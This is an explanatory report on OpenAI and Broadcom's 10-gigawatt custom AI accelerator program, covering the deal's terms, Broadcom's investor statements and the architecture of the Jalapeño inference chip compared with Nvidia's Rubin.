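# OpenAI and Broadcom's 10-gigawatt custom AI chip program

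## Background: AI chips, inference and the companies involved

OpenAI (2025), the company behind ChatGPT, announced on 13 October 2025 that it and the US chip company Broadcom would deploy 10 gigawatts of AI chips that OpenAI designed, starting in the second half of 2026 and finishing by the end of 2029. The first of these chips, Jalapeño, appeared in June 2026. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts in September that shipments had begun, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. OpenAI planned its first installations for the end of the year, but as of early December 2026 neither company has reported a rack in regular service.

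### Accelerators, training and inference

An accelerator is a chip that does the arithmetic of AI models quickly. A language model consists mostly of weights, often hundreds of billions of numbers that encode what the model has learned. Running the model means multiplying large tables of these weights by numbers that represent the text. An ordinary processor does a few of these multiplications at a time, while an accelerator has thousands of small arithmetic units working in parallel. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processing units, or GPUs, which are general-purpose chips also used for 3D rendering and scientific simulation (Hertz, 2026, *Meet Jalapeño*). A custom accelerator is designed for one buyer's needs. Broadcom calls it an XPU, while the rest of the industry usually calls it an ASIC, or application-specific integrated circuit.

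Training produces a model's weights. Over weeks or months, thousands of accelerators process an enormous body of text, repeatedly predicting the next piece, measuring the error and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce it. Inference comes afterwards, when the model uses the fixed weights to answer requests. The two jobs put different demands on a chip. Total speed matters most in training because nobody is waiting for each step. In inference, a person is usually waiting for the answer, so response time matters. The work also recurs with every request, and OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had over 800 million weekly users.

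Jalapeño is for inference only, so OpenAI remains "highly dependent" on Nvidia for training new models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). But OpenAI told Axios that it was also considering its own chips for training (*OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip*).

### Prefill and decode

Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Inference begins with prefill, in which the system processes all the tokens in the prompt together. In the next phase, decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before. According to OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), prefill is limited by the speed of arithmetic, and decode by memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move from memory to the arithmetic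 units.

For example, in round numbers, a model with 100 billion weights of half a byte each takes up 50 gigabytes. It might run on a chip that can read 10 terabytes a second from memory and do 10 quadrillion operations a second. Each token needs about two operations per weight, or 200 billion operations, which take the chip 0.02 milliseconds. In decode, the chip must first read every weight from memory, which takes 5 milliseconds, so its arithmetic units sit idle more than 99 percent of the time. Processing a prompt of 8,000 tokens is instead limited by arithmetic, which takes 160 milliseconds. Reading the weights still takes only 5 milliseconds, because the chip reads them once for all 8,000 tokens.

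Operators reduce the waste in decode by serving many users together, so that the chip reads the weights from memory once and produces one token for each user. On these numbers, the arithmetic would take as long as the memory reads at about 250 simultaneous users, if the weights were the only data that had to be moved.

For every token, the model computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values, which it needs again to calculate each later token. It stores them in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. All users share the same weights, but each conversation has its own KV cache, which grows with the conversation and which the chip must read from memory for every new token. Adding users therefore raises the total number of tokens per second but also lengthens each user's wait between tokens. Much of the argument over inference hardware is about how well a chip can balance total output against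 this delay. The delay matters most for AI agents, which take many steps in sequence, so small waits add up over a task.

### Memory and networks

The weights and the KV cache both sit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips right beside the accelerator, connected to it by a very wide link. Keeping the data this close saves time. Jalapeño has six such stacks, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip*.

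A model with a trillion weights of half a byte each takes up 500 gigabytes, more than the memory of any single current accelerator, so operators split large models over several accelerators. These accelerators have to exchange partial results many times for every token. The scale-up network carries this traffic over very fast links, which let a group of accelerators work on one model as a single machine. If this network is slow, expensive chips sit idle until the data arrives. The scale-out network joins these groups into a data center over slower links. OpenAI and Broadcom chose Ethernet, the standard that also connects office computers, for both networks.

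### Why the industry counts in gigawatts

A gigawatt is a billion watts, and the industry uses it to state how much computing capacity a company has or plans. Ten gigawatts is roughly what five Hoover Dams produce, or what more than 8 million American homes need (Mukesh, 2025, *OpenAI & Broadcom Partner To Develop 10 Gigawatts Of Custom AI Accelerators*). Counting chips would be less informative because chips differ so much. OpenAI rates Jalapeño at 700 watts, for example, and lists Nvidia's GB300 at 1,400. A plan that runs to 2029 will also include chips that do not exist yet, whereas companies have to secure sites and electricity years ahead. Gigawatts measure electricity use, however, so they do not show how many tokens the chips produce.

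Electricity is also scarce for many operators. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, says that data center power currently limits OpenAI, not budget or floor space. A company can order more accelerators within months, but the power a data center can use depends on its grid connection, cooling and backup supply, and grid connections regularly take longer than the hardware or the building. Some operators avoid the wait by installing gas turbines on site. Elon Musk's company xAI relies heavily on them at its Colossus 2 data center, whose grid connection lags far behind.

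When power is fixed, the useful measure of a chip is how many tokens it produces per second per kilowatt. A watt is one joule per second, so this is equivalent to measuring tokens per joule of energy, as Shan and colleagues note. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the Computex trade fair in 2026 that for the owner of a one-gigawatt site, "throughput per watt is revenue". A chip that produces a fifth fewer tokens per watt cuts the site's possible output by a fifth, and a lower purchase price may not make up for that.

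Money may also be a constraint. At the time of the deal, Fortune (2025) called OpenAI "fast-growing but unprofitable" and noted that the financing of such projects was often unclear. There are also physical limits besides power. Tan told analysts that Broadcom could ship significantly more chips than it forecast, but that customers might not be able to install them in time. CRN reports that the causes he named included delays in constructing data center buildings and a shortage of memory chips.

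### Who does what

OpenAI decides what the chip should do and how its parts fit together, and its engineers designed this architecture around the models and services it runs. OpenAI (2026) credits Broadcom with the "silicon implementation", which turns the logical description into a physical layout of transistors and wires that a factory can make and that meets the chip's speed and power targets. Broadcom also supplies the networking, including its Tomahawk switch chips.

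The next step is tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. Any later correction requires another manufacturing run. Chip engineers call each version a stepping and label it, with A0 for the first silicon and B0 for the next major version. The wait after tape-out is long. According to Shan and colleagues, Jalapeño taped out in November 2025, and by late August 2026 the team had worked with actual silicon for only three months, so about half a year must have passed before there was a chip to test.

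*OpenAI and Broadcom's AI chip has a name* (Nusca, 2026) reports that the factory belongs to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs. Celestica, a Canadian electronics manufacturer, supplies the boards and racks and integrates the system. The racks then go to data centers that OpenAI or its partners run. Tan has named Microsoft as one of those partners.

OpenAI and Broadcom describe their contributions a little differently. According to Axios, OpenAI did the core design, and Broadcom contributed specific expertise in connectivity and other areas. In the June announcement, Broadcom's Tan spoke of "co-developing our industry-leading silicon" with OpenAI. Both descriptions can be true, since architecture and implementation are each large undertakings, but the chip is a joint product even when it is called "OpenAI's chip" for short.

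### The case for a custom chip, and its costs

Nvidia is a merchant supplier, meaning it sells the same chips to many buyers, and its prices include a high profit margin. A company that commissions its own chip avoids that margin, though it still pays other companies. Shan and colleagues attribute part of Jalapeño's cost advantage to paying Broadcom's margins, which are lower than Nvidia's "though still high". Tan, whose company sells the chip, says running leading models on it costs half as much as on a GPU. Shan and colleagues estimate that it is about level with Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, in tokens per dollar. Their comparison applies a cost-saving software technique only to Nvidia's system.

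The other economic reason is that a custom chip can fit its work more closely. A GPU has circuits and memory paths for a wide range of tasks, and according to Hertz, language-model inference underuses many of them while they still take up chip area and power. Inference repeats a narrow set of operations, so a designer who knows them can devote all of the chip's area and power to what they need. Designers must judge how narrowly to specialize, because models change faster than chips do. Tan told analysts that a chip optimized for a customer's "particular" workloads will outperform any GPU. Shan and colleagues say Jalapeño is a general inference chip, not one specialized for OpenAI's models, and in their tests it also ran models from other developers. If so, the gain comes much more from leaving out what inference does not need than from tailoring the chip to ChatGPT.

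Companies also want to control their chip supply. Tan argues that anyone who hopes to lead in AI "cannot, should not" rely on another company's GPU. This is also a sales argument, and custom chips shift some of OpenAI's dependence to Broadcom and TSMC, which must deliver them. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware program, told Axios that Nvidia, AMD and the chip company Cerebras all remain part of its computing supply.

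To get these gains, a buyer must first pay the high cost of designing an advanced chip, which is about the same whether it installs ten thousand chips or a million. Suppose, for illustration, that a program costs $1 billion and each chip then saves $5,000 compared with a GPU. The buyer breaks even at 200,000 chips. At 700 watts each, those chips draw 140 megawatts, a small fraction of what OpenAI plans but more than most companies will ever need. Custom accelerators therefore make sense only for the very largest buyers.

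OpenAI also has to develop its own software for the chip. Nvidia's customers get CUDA, a programming system developed over many years, while OpenAI's team started from zero. Each new family of models needs new kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on the chip. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* calls the maturity of the software a weak point. Shan and colleagues consider the software "already proven", largely because OpenAI's own AI models now write much of the code. Their evidence is a few open models running on engineering samples in a laboratory, which is impressive for a new chip but a much smaller test than running a service with hundreds of millions of users.

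Finally, the chip may fail or arrive too late to matter. Shan and colleagues write that first-generation chips are generally not competitive, and that Meta's and Microsoft's efforts have not got off the ground despite a much longer run. Both companies do have their own chips, Meta's MTIA and Microsoft's Maia, so the failure is one of scale. Even a sound design may fall behind, because Nvidia keeps releasing new generations while a custom chip is being manufactured. OpenAI also has no plans to offer Jalapeño to anyone else, so if its own demand fell short, it would lack the established market that GPU owners have for their surplus.

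The main precedent is Google's tensor processing unit, or TPU, also developed with Broadcom. The TPU line includes chips for training as well as inference, and it has outside customers. Tan said in September that Broadcom would deliver 1 gigawatt of Ironwood, the seventh generation, to OpenAI's rival Anthropic in 2026, and another 5 gigawatts of the next generation, version 8i, in 2027. Google has also brought in a second design partner, the Taiwanese firm MediaTek, for version v8t, which suggests that a buyer with its own architecture need not stay tied to one supplier. Tan's account suggests that changing partners is hard, however. According to Statementdog's transcript of the call, *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, he said that Broadcom's version was shipping ahead of MediaTek's even though work on MediaTek's had begun earlier. The TPU is good evidence that a custom chip made with Broadcom can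 reach gigawatt volumes, but weaker evidence that OpenAI can meet its schedule, since Google's line was in its seventh generation by the time of the Anthropic deliveries and OpenAI plans to reach 10 gigawatts about three years after installing its first.

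## What the two companies have agreed and announced

OpenAI and Broadcom announced the target of 10 gigawatts by the end of 2029 in a short press release on 13 October 2025. Their contracts are not public, so outsiders have to rely on the release and on what Broadcom's executives have since told investors.

### The October 2025 announcement

The companies announced "a collaboration for 10 gigawatts of custom AI accelerators". They did not tie the figure to one chip or to inference. Tan now counts both Jalapeño and its successor towards OpenAI's volumes, according to Statementdog, and a third generation is in development. Much of the total may therefore come from chips that follow Jalapeño.

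According to the press release, OpenAI "will design the accelerators and systems", which include the equipment around the chip, and the two companies will develop and deploy them together. Elsewhere in the release, however, the companies write that they will "co-develop" the systems, and Tan speaks of co-developing the accelerators as well. The two accounts of who designed what resurfaced when the companies unveiled the chip in June 2026.

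The clause on networking is the most restrictive. The racks are to be "scaled entirely with Ethernet and other connectivity solutions from Broadcom", in both the scale-up and scale-out networks. Charlie Kawwas, who runs Broadcom's semiconductor business, said the racks would also include its optical parts and its PCIe products, which link components inside a server. Broadcom therefore sells networking equipment as well as accelerators for every OpenAI rack, and the networking equipment is more profitable. Kirsten Spears, then Broadcom's chief financial officer, told analysts in June 2026 that networking had "very rich margins" and custom accelerators lower ones, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. Networking made up almost 40 percent of Broadcom's AI revenue that quarter, though Tan thought about 30 percent was more normal.

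Broadcom is to deploy the racks, with the start "targeted" for the second half of 2026 and completion by the end of 2029. The companies set no milestones in between, and deploying a handful of racks in December 2026 would meet the starting date. They say the racks will go to "OpenAI's facilities and partner data centers" but don't name a site or a partner.

OpenAI told Fortune that the deal included no investment or stock, unlike its agreements with Nvidia and AMD a few weeks earlier. Nvidia had planned to invest in OpenAI, and AMD had offered it shares. Broadcom would make its money by selling hardware.

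### Contracts for chips, a term sheet for racks

The companies said they already had "long-standing agreements on the co-development and supply of the AI accelerators". They had also signed a term sheet for the racks, which combine those accelerators with Broadcom's networking.

Morrison Foerster (2025), the law firm that advised OpenAI, also refers to agreements for co-development and supply, so there is little doubt that the chip contracts exist, but their terms are less clear. A development contract usually settles who does which engineering work, who pays for it and who owns the result. A supply contract sets the terms on which the customer can order chips, but it need not commit the customer to a particular number. Buyers often commit to quantities only later, through purchase orders. A supply agreement therefore does not show that OpenAI had agreed to buy 10 gigawatts of hardware.

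A term sheet summarizes, often in only a few pages, the main terms that two parties intend to put into a full contract. In US practice most of it is usually non-binding, except for side clauses such as a duty to keep the talks confidential or a temporary ban on negotiating with others. Either party can normally still walk away from the deal. But parties can also write a term sheet to be binding, and some courts enforce a promise to negotiate in good faith on its terms. In *SIGA v. PharmAthene* (2013), for example, the Delaware Supreme Court held that a company that broke such a promise could owe damages for the lost deal. Outsiders cannot tell how much of OpenAI and Broadcom's term sheet is binding without seeing the document.

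Tan's answer to an analyst suggests that the agreement was fairly loose. On Broadcom's earnings call of 11 December 2025, Christopher Rolland asked whether the OpenAI deal was a general agreement and so not binding. Tan neither accepted nor rejected that description. He called the 10 gigawatts "an agreement to be aligned" on development over 2027 to 2029, according to AlphaStreet's *Broadcom Inc (AVGO) Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). He distinguished this from the accelerator program, which he said was very advanced and "will have a committed element". The future tense suggests that OpenAI had not yet committed to a volume two months after the announcement.

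### What the companies left out

The companies disclosed no financial terms, according to Converge Digest, but Broadcom's later remarks allow a rough estimate of its revenue from the program. In June 2026 an analyst recalled Tan's earlier figures of $15 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt. In September, according to CRN, Tan spoke of shipping $350 billion of AI semiconductors over two years, corresponding to 30 gigawatts of capacity. That is about $12 billion per gigawatt. At these rates, 10 gigawatts would bring Broadcom between $120 billion and $200 billion. The rates are averages over all its customers, so OpenAI's price may differ, and they exclude the buildings and the power supply.

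The companies did not announce yearly volumes either. OpenAI could meet the target by installing a steady amount each year or by installing most of it in 2029, but the steady path would require much more money and electricity early on. The companies also did not mention penalties, so the public cannot tell which of them would bear the loss if Broadcom delivers late or OpenAI orders less than planned.

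The companies did not say what the 10 gigawatts covers. RTÉ's *OpenAI taps Broadcom to build its first AI processor* treated it as the power the chips themselves consume. It could also mean the power that complete racks draw, including processors and network switches, or all the power a site takes from the grid, including cooling. The number of accelerators differs by millions depending on which definition is used.

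### How the deal came about

According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI and Broadcom had been working together for more than 18 months by October 2025, so they began in spring 2024 or earlier. Richard Ho, who had previously worked on Google's TPU, led the OpenAI hardware team responsible for the project. Reuters and Bloomberg had already reported OpenAI's plan to design an inference chip with Broadcom and TSMC, and IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI and Broadcom in $10B deal to make custom AI chips* lists their coverage.

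The scale was new in October, as was the extension from chips to racks and networks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, explained the wider scope in a podcast that the companies released the same day. "These things have gotten so complex you need the whole thing," he said, according to The American Bazaar. The companies announced the 10 gigawatts before sending their first chip design, Jalapeño, to the factory in November 2025.

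In September 2025, a month before the announcement, Broadcom told investors that an unnamed new customer had ordered more than $10 billion of AI infrastructure. The press widely identified the buyer as OpenAI, according to The Armchair Trader, and analysts at Bernstein and Jefferies raised their price targets for Broadcom's stock.

Tan revealed on the December call that the buyer was Anthropic, which Channel Dive also reported. The order was for racks of Google's Ironwood TPU, and Anthropic had since ordered another $11 billion worth for delivery in late 2026. The press had been right that OpenAI was developing a chip with Broadcom but wrong about who placed the order. Some accounts still give $10 billion as the price of the OpenAI deal, a figure easily confused with 10 gigawatts, but at Broadcom's usual revenue per gigawatt, that amount would pay for less than one gigawatt.

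On the same call, Tan said that a fifth accelerator customer, again unnamed, had placed a $1 billion order for delivery in late 2026. Two analysts asked whether this was OpenAI, and Tan refused to answer, saying only that it was "a real customer". The delivery date fits OpenAI, whose chip was due to enter production at about that time. It also fits two other customers whose shipments were to begin in late 2026, and whom Tan still had not named in June 2026. The order is therefore poor evidence of what OpenAI has bought.

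### What Broadcom has told investors since

In December 2025, Tan also lowered expectations for the announced start. He told the analyst Ben Reitzes that the 10 gigawatts were "more like '27, '28, '29" and that Broadcom did not "expect much in '26". This is consistent with a first installation in late 2026, but it means almost the whole program has to fit into three years.

In March 2026 Broadcom said it expected to ship about 10 gigawatts in 2027 and to earn more than $100 billion from AI chips that year. Tan confirmed that guidance in June. This 10-gigawatt figure covers all of Broadcom's customers and is separate from the 10 gigawatts in the OpenAI program.

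On the call of 3 June 2026, Tan said that Broadcom had delivered silicon to OpenAI and was on track for production late in the year. He also cited "a contractual commitment to deploy" 1.3 gigawatts in 2027, which counts towards the 10 gigawatts announced the year before. In December he had promised that part of the total would be committed, but had not said how much. The 1.3 gigawatts is 13 percent of the total, and Tan mentioned no contractual commitment for the rest.

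Tan did not specify what OpenAI and Broadcom have each committed to do. Most likely, OpenAI has committed to take the chips and Broadcom to supply them. He gave more detail about some other customers. According to MarketBeat's transcript, he said that Meta's first order, for 1 gigawatt, had arrived and that the two unnamed customers had placed purchase orders worth $6 billion. He mentioned no order or dollar amount for OpenAI. OpenAI may well have placed orders, but investors could not infer that from the call.

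Broadcom's part in the racks also became less clear in June. When the analyst Ross Seymore asked about racks versus chips, Tan replied, "No rack. It's all chips." Spears added that Broadcom was only in the chip business. Six months earlier, Tan had described the Anthropic order as a "system sale" for which Broadcom would take full responsibility. In June, the two executives were speaking about the business as a whole, and neither mentioned the OpenAI term sheet, under which Broadcom was to deploy racks. Since Celestica now supplies Jalapeño's racks, Broadcom seems to have narrowed its role to the accelerators and networking inside the racks.

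On the June 2026 call, Tan dated the OpenAI agreement to 2025, though some web pages that circulated in April 2026 presented it as new. The large agreements Broadcom announced that April were a long-term contract with Google for several generations of TPUs, a deal with Anthropic for more TPU capacity from 2027, and a deal with Meta for 3 gigawatts of Meta's own chips through 2028.

On 2 September 2026 Tan confirmed the 1.3 gigawatts for 2027. He also said Broadcom had "line of sight" to more than 5 gigawatts at OpenAI in 2028, from Jalapeño and its successor. That would make OpenAI the second-largest customer for Broadcom's custom accelerators. "Line of sight" is a sales term for business a company expects, and it does not imply a signed order.

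Together, these figures give a rough yearly schedule, which the companies left out in October 2025. If the 5 gigawatts are for 2028 alone, which is the natural reading, OpenAI will have about 6.3 gigawatts by the end of that year and would need another 3.7 in 2029, less than the year before. The difficult year is 2028, when installations have to grow almost fourfold, partly with a chip that had not taped out by September 2026. This is possible based on the record of the first chip, Jalapeño, which went from tape-out in November 2025 to first shipments by early August 2026. A successor that taped out at the end of 2026 and moved at the same pace would start shipping in the autumn of 2027, leaving little time for a major correction.

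Tan did not specify whether the years he gave for OpenAI's gigawatts were calendar years or Broadcom's fiscal years, which end about two months earlier. He said in June that most of Broadcom's total shipments for 2027 would come in the second half. If OpenAI's follow the same pattern, a delay of a few months could push much of the 1.3 gigawatts into 2028.

The September call is the most recent. Broadcom is due to report its next results on 9 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Broadcom Results Put AI Demand and Capacity to the Test* (2026).

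### How far company statements can be trusted

Broadcom is a listed company, and US securities law treats its claims about the present more strictly than its forecasts. The law generally protects a forecast if the company identifies it as one and warns investors of the risks, which is why each call opens with a reference to risk factors. It does not protect a false claim that a contract exists or that chips have shipped. Tan's statement about the 1.3 gigawatts is therefore good evidence that OpenAI and Broadcom have signed some kind of contract for that volume. But investors have not seen the contract, and it may let OpenAI postpone or cancel.

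The 5 gigawatts for 2028 are a forecast, though Broadcom has committed some of its own resources to it. Tan said in September that the company had secured the supply to double its AI revenue again in fiscal 2028, to $230 billion. Broadcom probably expects its customers to buy, since it would suffer if it reserved factory capacity and materials two years ahead and they did not. But its confidence is little evidence that OpenAI will have the money. Amie Thuener, who succeeded Spears as chief financial officer, told investors that OpenAI and Anthropic both need help to cover the gap between their current cash flow and the upfront cost.

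Shipments are also a poor measure of working capacity. Tan expects to ship the $350 billion of semiconductors within two years but said this "doesn't necessarily mean all 30 gigawatts need to have been deployed" by then. Broadcom earns its revenue when it delivers the chips, even if they then sit in a warehouse until a building or grid connection is ready. The target announced in October 2025 is for deployed racks, so Broadcom could deliver everything OpenAI ordered while the program is well behind schedule.

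Tan's claims about performance deserve the most caution, because he is selling the chip. CRN reported that in September he called Jalapeño "comparable to Vera Rubin GPUs" on OpenAI's workloads. Statementdog's transcript instead has "very robust GPUs", presumably a mishearing, which loses the testable comparison with Nvidia's newest system. Even in CRN's version, Tan gave no model, speed or power figure, so nobody could check the claim from the call alone.

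## How the Jalapeño chip works

OpenAI's engineers presented Jalapeño's design on 25 August 2026 at Hot Chips, an annual conference for chip designers. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) covers their slides one by one, and Shan and colleagues added details from a visit to OpenAI's laboratory. Jalapeño has less arithmetic capacity and memory than Nvidia's newest GPU, Rubin. Its designers concentrated on reducing the time that arithmetic units spend waiting for data, which they blame for much of the gap between an accelerator's rated and actual speed.

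### Specifications

The Jalapeño package holds one large compute die, six stacks of HBM4, and a smaller die for the connections to other chips. A die is a single piece of silicon, and HBM4 is the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory. A factory prints a die by projecting its pattern through a mask, and the projected area cannot exceed 858 square millimeters. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* estimated from photographs that the compute die covers about 840 square millimeters, nearly the maximum. TSMC makes the compute die in N3P, one of its 3-nanometer processes. Rubin joins two dies of similar size from the same process in one package.

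A die this large is likely to have a flaw. At 0.1 defects per square centimeter, for example, only about 43 percent of dies would have no defects. OpenAI therefore designed Jalapeño to work with some of its cores or data channels switched off, according to Shan and colleagues.

The table compares the two packages, with peak arithmetic in petaflops, or quadrillions of operations per second. Rubin's power range is twice the 900 to 1,150 watts that Shan and colleagues give for each of its dies. The last three rows come from dividing values in the other rows.

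| | Jalapeño | Nvidia Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Compute dies | 1 | 2 |
| Manufacturing process | TSMC N3P | TSMC N3P |
| Peak 4-bit arithmetic | 13.4 petaflops (B0 stepping) | 35 petaflops |
| Peak 8-bit arithmetic | 3.4 petaflops | 17.5 petaflops |
| Memory | 216 GiB of HBM4 in 6 stacks | 288 GB of HBM4 in 8 stacks |
| Memory bandwidth | 15.4 terabytes a second | 19.2 terabytes a second |
| Rated power | 700 watts | 1,800 to 2,300 watts |
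| 4-bit teraflops per watt | 19 | 15 to 19 |
| Bandwidth per watt | 22 gigabytes a second | 8 to 11 gigabytes a second |
| 4-bit operations per byte read | 870 | 1,820 |

Rubin outperforms Jalapeño on every absolute measure, but it needs about two and a half to three times the power. Per watt, Jalapeño matches Rubin in 4-bit arithmetic when Rubin runs at its lower power setting, and it has at least twice the memory bandwidth. Much of that bandwidth comes from Jalapeño's early use of HBM4. Shan and colleagues note that Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium chips did not yet have HBM4, and that Jalapeño runs each memory connection at about 10 gigabits a second, slightly faster than Rubin's 9.6.

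The Rubin column leaves out two figures that often appear elsewhere, 50 petaflops for inference and 22 terabytes a second of bandwidth. Nvidia advertises the 50 petaflops, but that figure counts sparsity, a technique in which the chip drops two of every four values and skips the work on them. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, point out that Nvidia has published no data on how much accuracy is lost this way, so the 35 petaflops without sparsity are the fairer comparison. The bandwidth figure of 22 appeared in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference*, but Nvidia now lists 19.2.

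Jalapeño depends heavily on 4-bit numbers for its speed. OpenAI's peak figure of 13.4 petaflops assumes that both the weights and the numbers they multiply are in a 4-bit format called MXFP4. At 8 bits, the peak falls by three quarters, to the 3.4 petaflops reported in Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), while Rubin's falls by half. Rubin can then do five times as much arithmetic per package as Jalapeño and, at its lower power setting, twice as much per watt. Any part of a model that needs more than 4 bits of precision runs far more slowly on Jalapeño. Tom's Hardware doubts that MXFP4 is precise enough for training, which fits OpenAI's decision to build the chip for inference only.

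### Which figures belong to which stepping

OpenAI tested a slightly different version of the chip from the one in the table. All the results it published in August came from A0, the first silicon, while B0 was still in the factory. Shan and colleagues attribute the 13.4 petaflops to B0, which they say delivers roughly 25 percent more performance per watt than A0. OpenAI's specification slide, as ServeTheHome reports it, lists 13.4 petaflops without specifying A0 or B0.

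According to Tom's Hardware, the silicon in OpenAI's laboratory ran at 1.70 gigahertz, and the engineers planned to raise this to as much as 1.80. Peak arithmetic rises in proportion to clock speed, so if the 13.4 petaflops figure assumes the higher speed, A0 would peak at about 12.7 petaflops. That 6 percent difference is far too small to explain a 25 percent gain per watt, and a faster clock normally uses more power. Most of the gain would have to come from circuits that draw less power or spend less time idle.

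In August the 25 percent was also still a forecast, since B0 had not come back from the factory, so adding it to the published test results would combine a prediction with a measurement. The 700-watt rating is somewhat conservative, at least for A0, because OpenAI measured sustained power of no more than 550 watts in its tests.

### Why small delays matter

Tom's Hardware calculated that the 128 chips in one Jalapeño rack have enough combined memory bandwidth to read a model with a trillion 4-bit weights more than 2,000 times a second. If bandwidth were the only limit and each reading produced one token, a single user would get over 2,000 tokens a second. On a slide, OpenAI put the ceiling at 1,000 to 2,000 tokens a second, and the engineers acknowledged that the real system is well below that. In the August tests, the best result on a model of that size was about 700 tokens a second.

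Part of the shortfall comes from delays that don't shrink when there is less work. Suppose a model has 60 layers with five operations each, and every operation loses one microsecond waiting for data or for other cores. The delays add up to 0.3 milliseconds per token, which is 6 percent of the time for a system that takes 5 milliseconds per token, but 30 percent for a system with a target of 1 millisecond.

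GPUs hide most such delays by keeping a lot of work in progress. If a request to memory takes half a microsecond, a chip with 15.4 terabytes a second of bandwidth must keep 7.7 megabytes of requests in progress to use all of it. Hundreds of users and large matrices easily provide enough work, but one user who wants a fast answer may not. OpenAI's engineers therefore tried to shorten the delays in the memory, the matrix engine and the cores.

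### Memory in slices

On a GPU, any core can read any part of the memory through a shared system of caches and connections. This is convenient for programmers, but requests travel a long way and compete with each other. More bandwidth does not necessarily shorten the delay. Ibarra and colleagues say Rubin has much more bandwidth than the previous generation, Blackwell, but doubt that requests arrive any sooner.

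Jalapeño has 64 groups of cores, which OpenAI calls core slices, and each has its own share of the HBM next to it. If the HBM is divided evenly, each group gets about 3.4 GiB of memory and 240 gigabytes a second of bandwidth. Software distributes the model's weights across these memory shares before the first request arrives. When a user sends a prompt, the KV cache for that conversation also goes into chosen shares and stays there. Each group of cores then reads mostly from its own memory over a short path with little competition.

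However, no slice can finish a layer of the model alone. In a multiplication with 8,192 input numbers, for example, each slice might hold the weights for 128 of them. Each slice computes part of every output, and the chip must then add the 64 parts together. Jalapeño has a separate network for such collective operations, in which all the cores combine or exchange results in a fixed pattern. Because the pattern is known in advance, the network can be simple and fast, and the cores can often keep calculating while it works. Other traffic uses a more flexible general network, which also connects to the other chips.

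Shan and colleagues think this simpler arrangement uses much less power than Nvidia's and Google's designs. But it is less flexible. A core that needs data from a distant slice has to use the slower general network, so software must decide carefully where everything goes. The work must also be divided evenly among the slices. If one slice has twice its share, the other 63 finish early and sit idle. Weights are easy to divide evenly because they never change, but conversations start, grow and end unpredictably, and their caches have to fit around each other.

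### The matrix engine

According to Shan and colleagues, Jalapeño multiplies matrices (tables of numbers) with a weight-stationary systolic array, a grid of small calculating units similar to the one in Google's TPU. TechInsights infers the same from OpenAI's patents. Each unit loads one weight and holds it while the numbers that represent the tokens flow through the grid. The unit multiplies each number that reaches it by its weight, adds the product to a running total and passes the total to its neighbor. The finished sums come out at the edge of the grid.

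This saves energy because moving a number across a chip usually takes more energy than multiplying it. With a prompt of 8,000 tokens, a unit can load a weight once and use it 8,000 times. The benefit is much smaller in decode, where the chip uses each weight only once per token for a single user. The grid then spends much of its time loading new weights, unless it can load the next block while working on the current one.

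Large grids also waste capacity on matrices that do not fit them. A grid 256 units wide needs two passes for a matrix 300 columns wide, and the second pass uses only 44 columns, which wastes over 40 percent of the total capacity. A grid 64 units wide needs five passes but wastes only 6 percent. Jalapeño accepts smaller matrices than the TPU does. Shan and colleagues expect it to avoid the sudden drops in speed that awkward matrix shapes cause on chips with very large grids. They include the TPU, Trainium and the start-up Etched's chips in that group.

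Small matrices are common in current models. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. If 200 tokens each use 8 of 256 experts, the average expert receives about six tokens, which form a very narrow matrix.

Small grids use each incoming number in fewer multiplications. A number crossing a grid 256 units wide is multiplied by 256 weights, compared with only 64 in a grid 64 units wide. A chip with the narrower grid must therefore bring in four times as many numbers for the same amount of arithmetic, which takes extra wiring and power. OpenAI calls the supported dimensions "small" without giving a size, so it is hard to say how much extra wiring and power Jalapeño needs. AI-assisted design also reduced the area of the chip's arithmetic circuits.

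Each core group also has vector units, which apply one operation to a whole row of numbers, and scalar units for control and addresses. Between multiplications, these units handle steps the grid cannot, such as turning raw scores into the proportions that determine how much each earlier token counts.

### Cores with caches

An arithmetic unit can only use data already in the small, fast memory inside its core. In most accelerators, software manages this memory. The program requests a block of data in advance, continues with other work, then waits at a barrier until the data has arrived. In Rubin, a dedicated engine called the Tensor Memory Accelerator calculates addresses and loads blocks of data into the cores' local memory.

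OpenAI chose a design closer to that of an ordinary computer processor. Jalapeño's cores have an L1 cache, a small memory that automatically keeps recently used data. They also execute instructions out of order, so while one instruction waits for data, the core can run later ones that don't depend on it. Shan and colleagues call this a large departure from other accelerators. It is meant to reduce the waits at barriers, which take a fixed amount of time however small the operation.

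The cache only helps if the data is there in time, so the chip has to prefetch, or request data before the cores need it. If a prefetch is late and the data takes half a microsecond to arrive, a core running at 1.70 gigahertz may lose up to 850 cycles. The circuits for caching and reordering also use chip area and power that could have gone to arithmetic.

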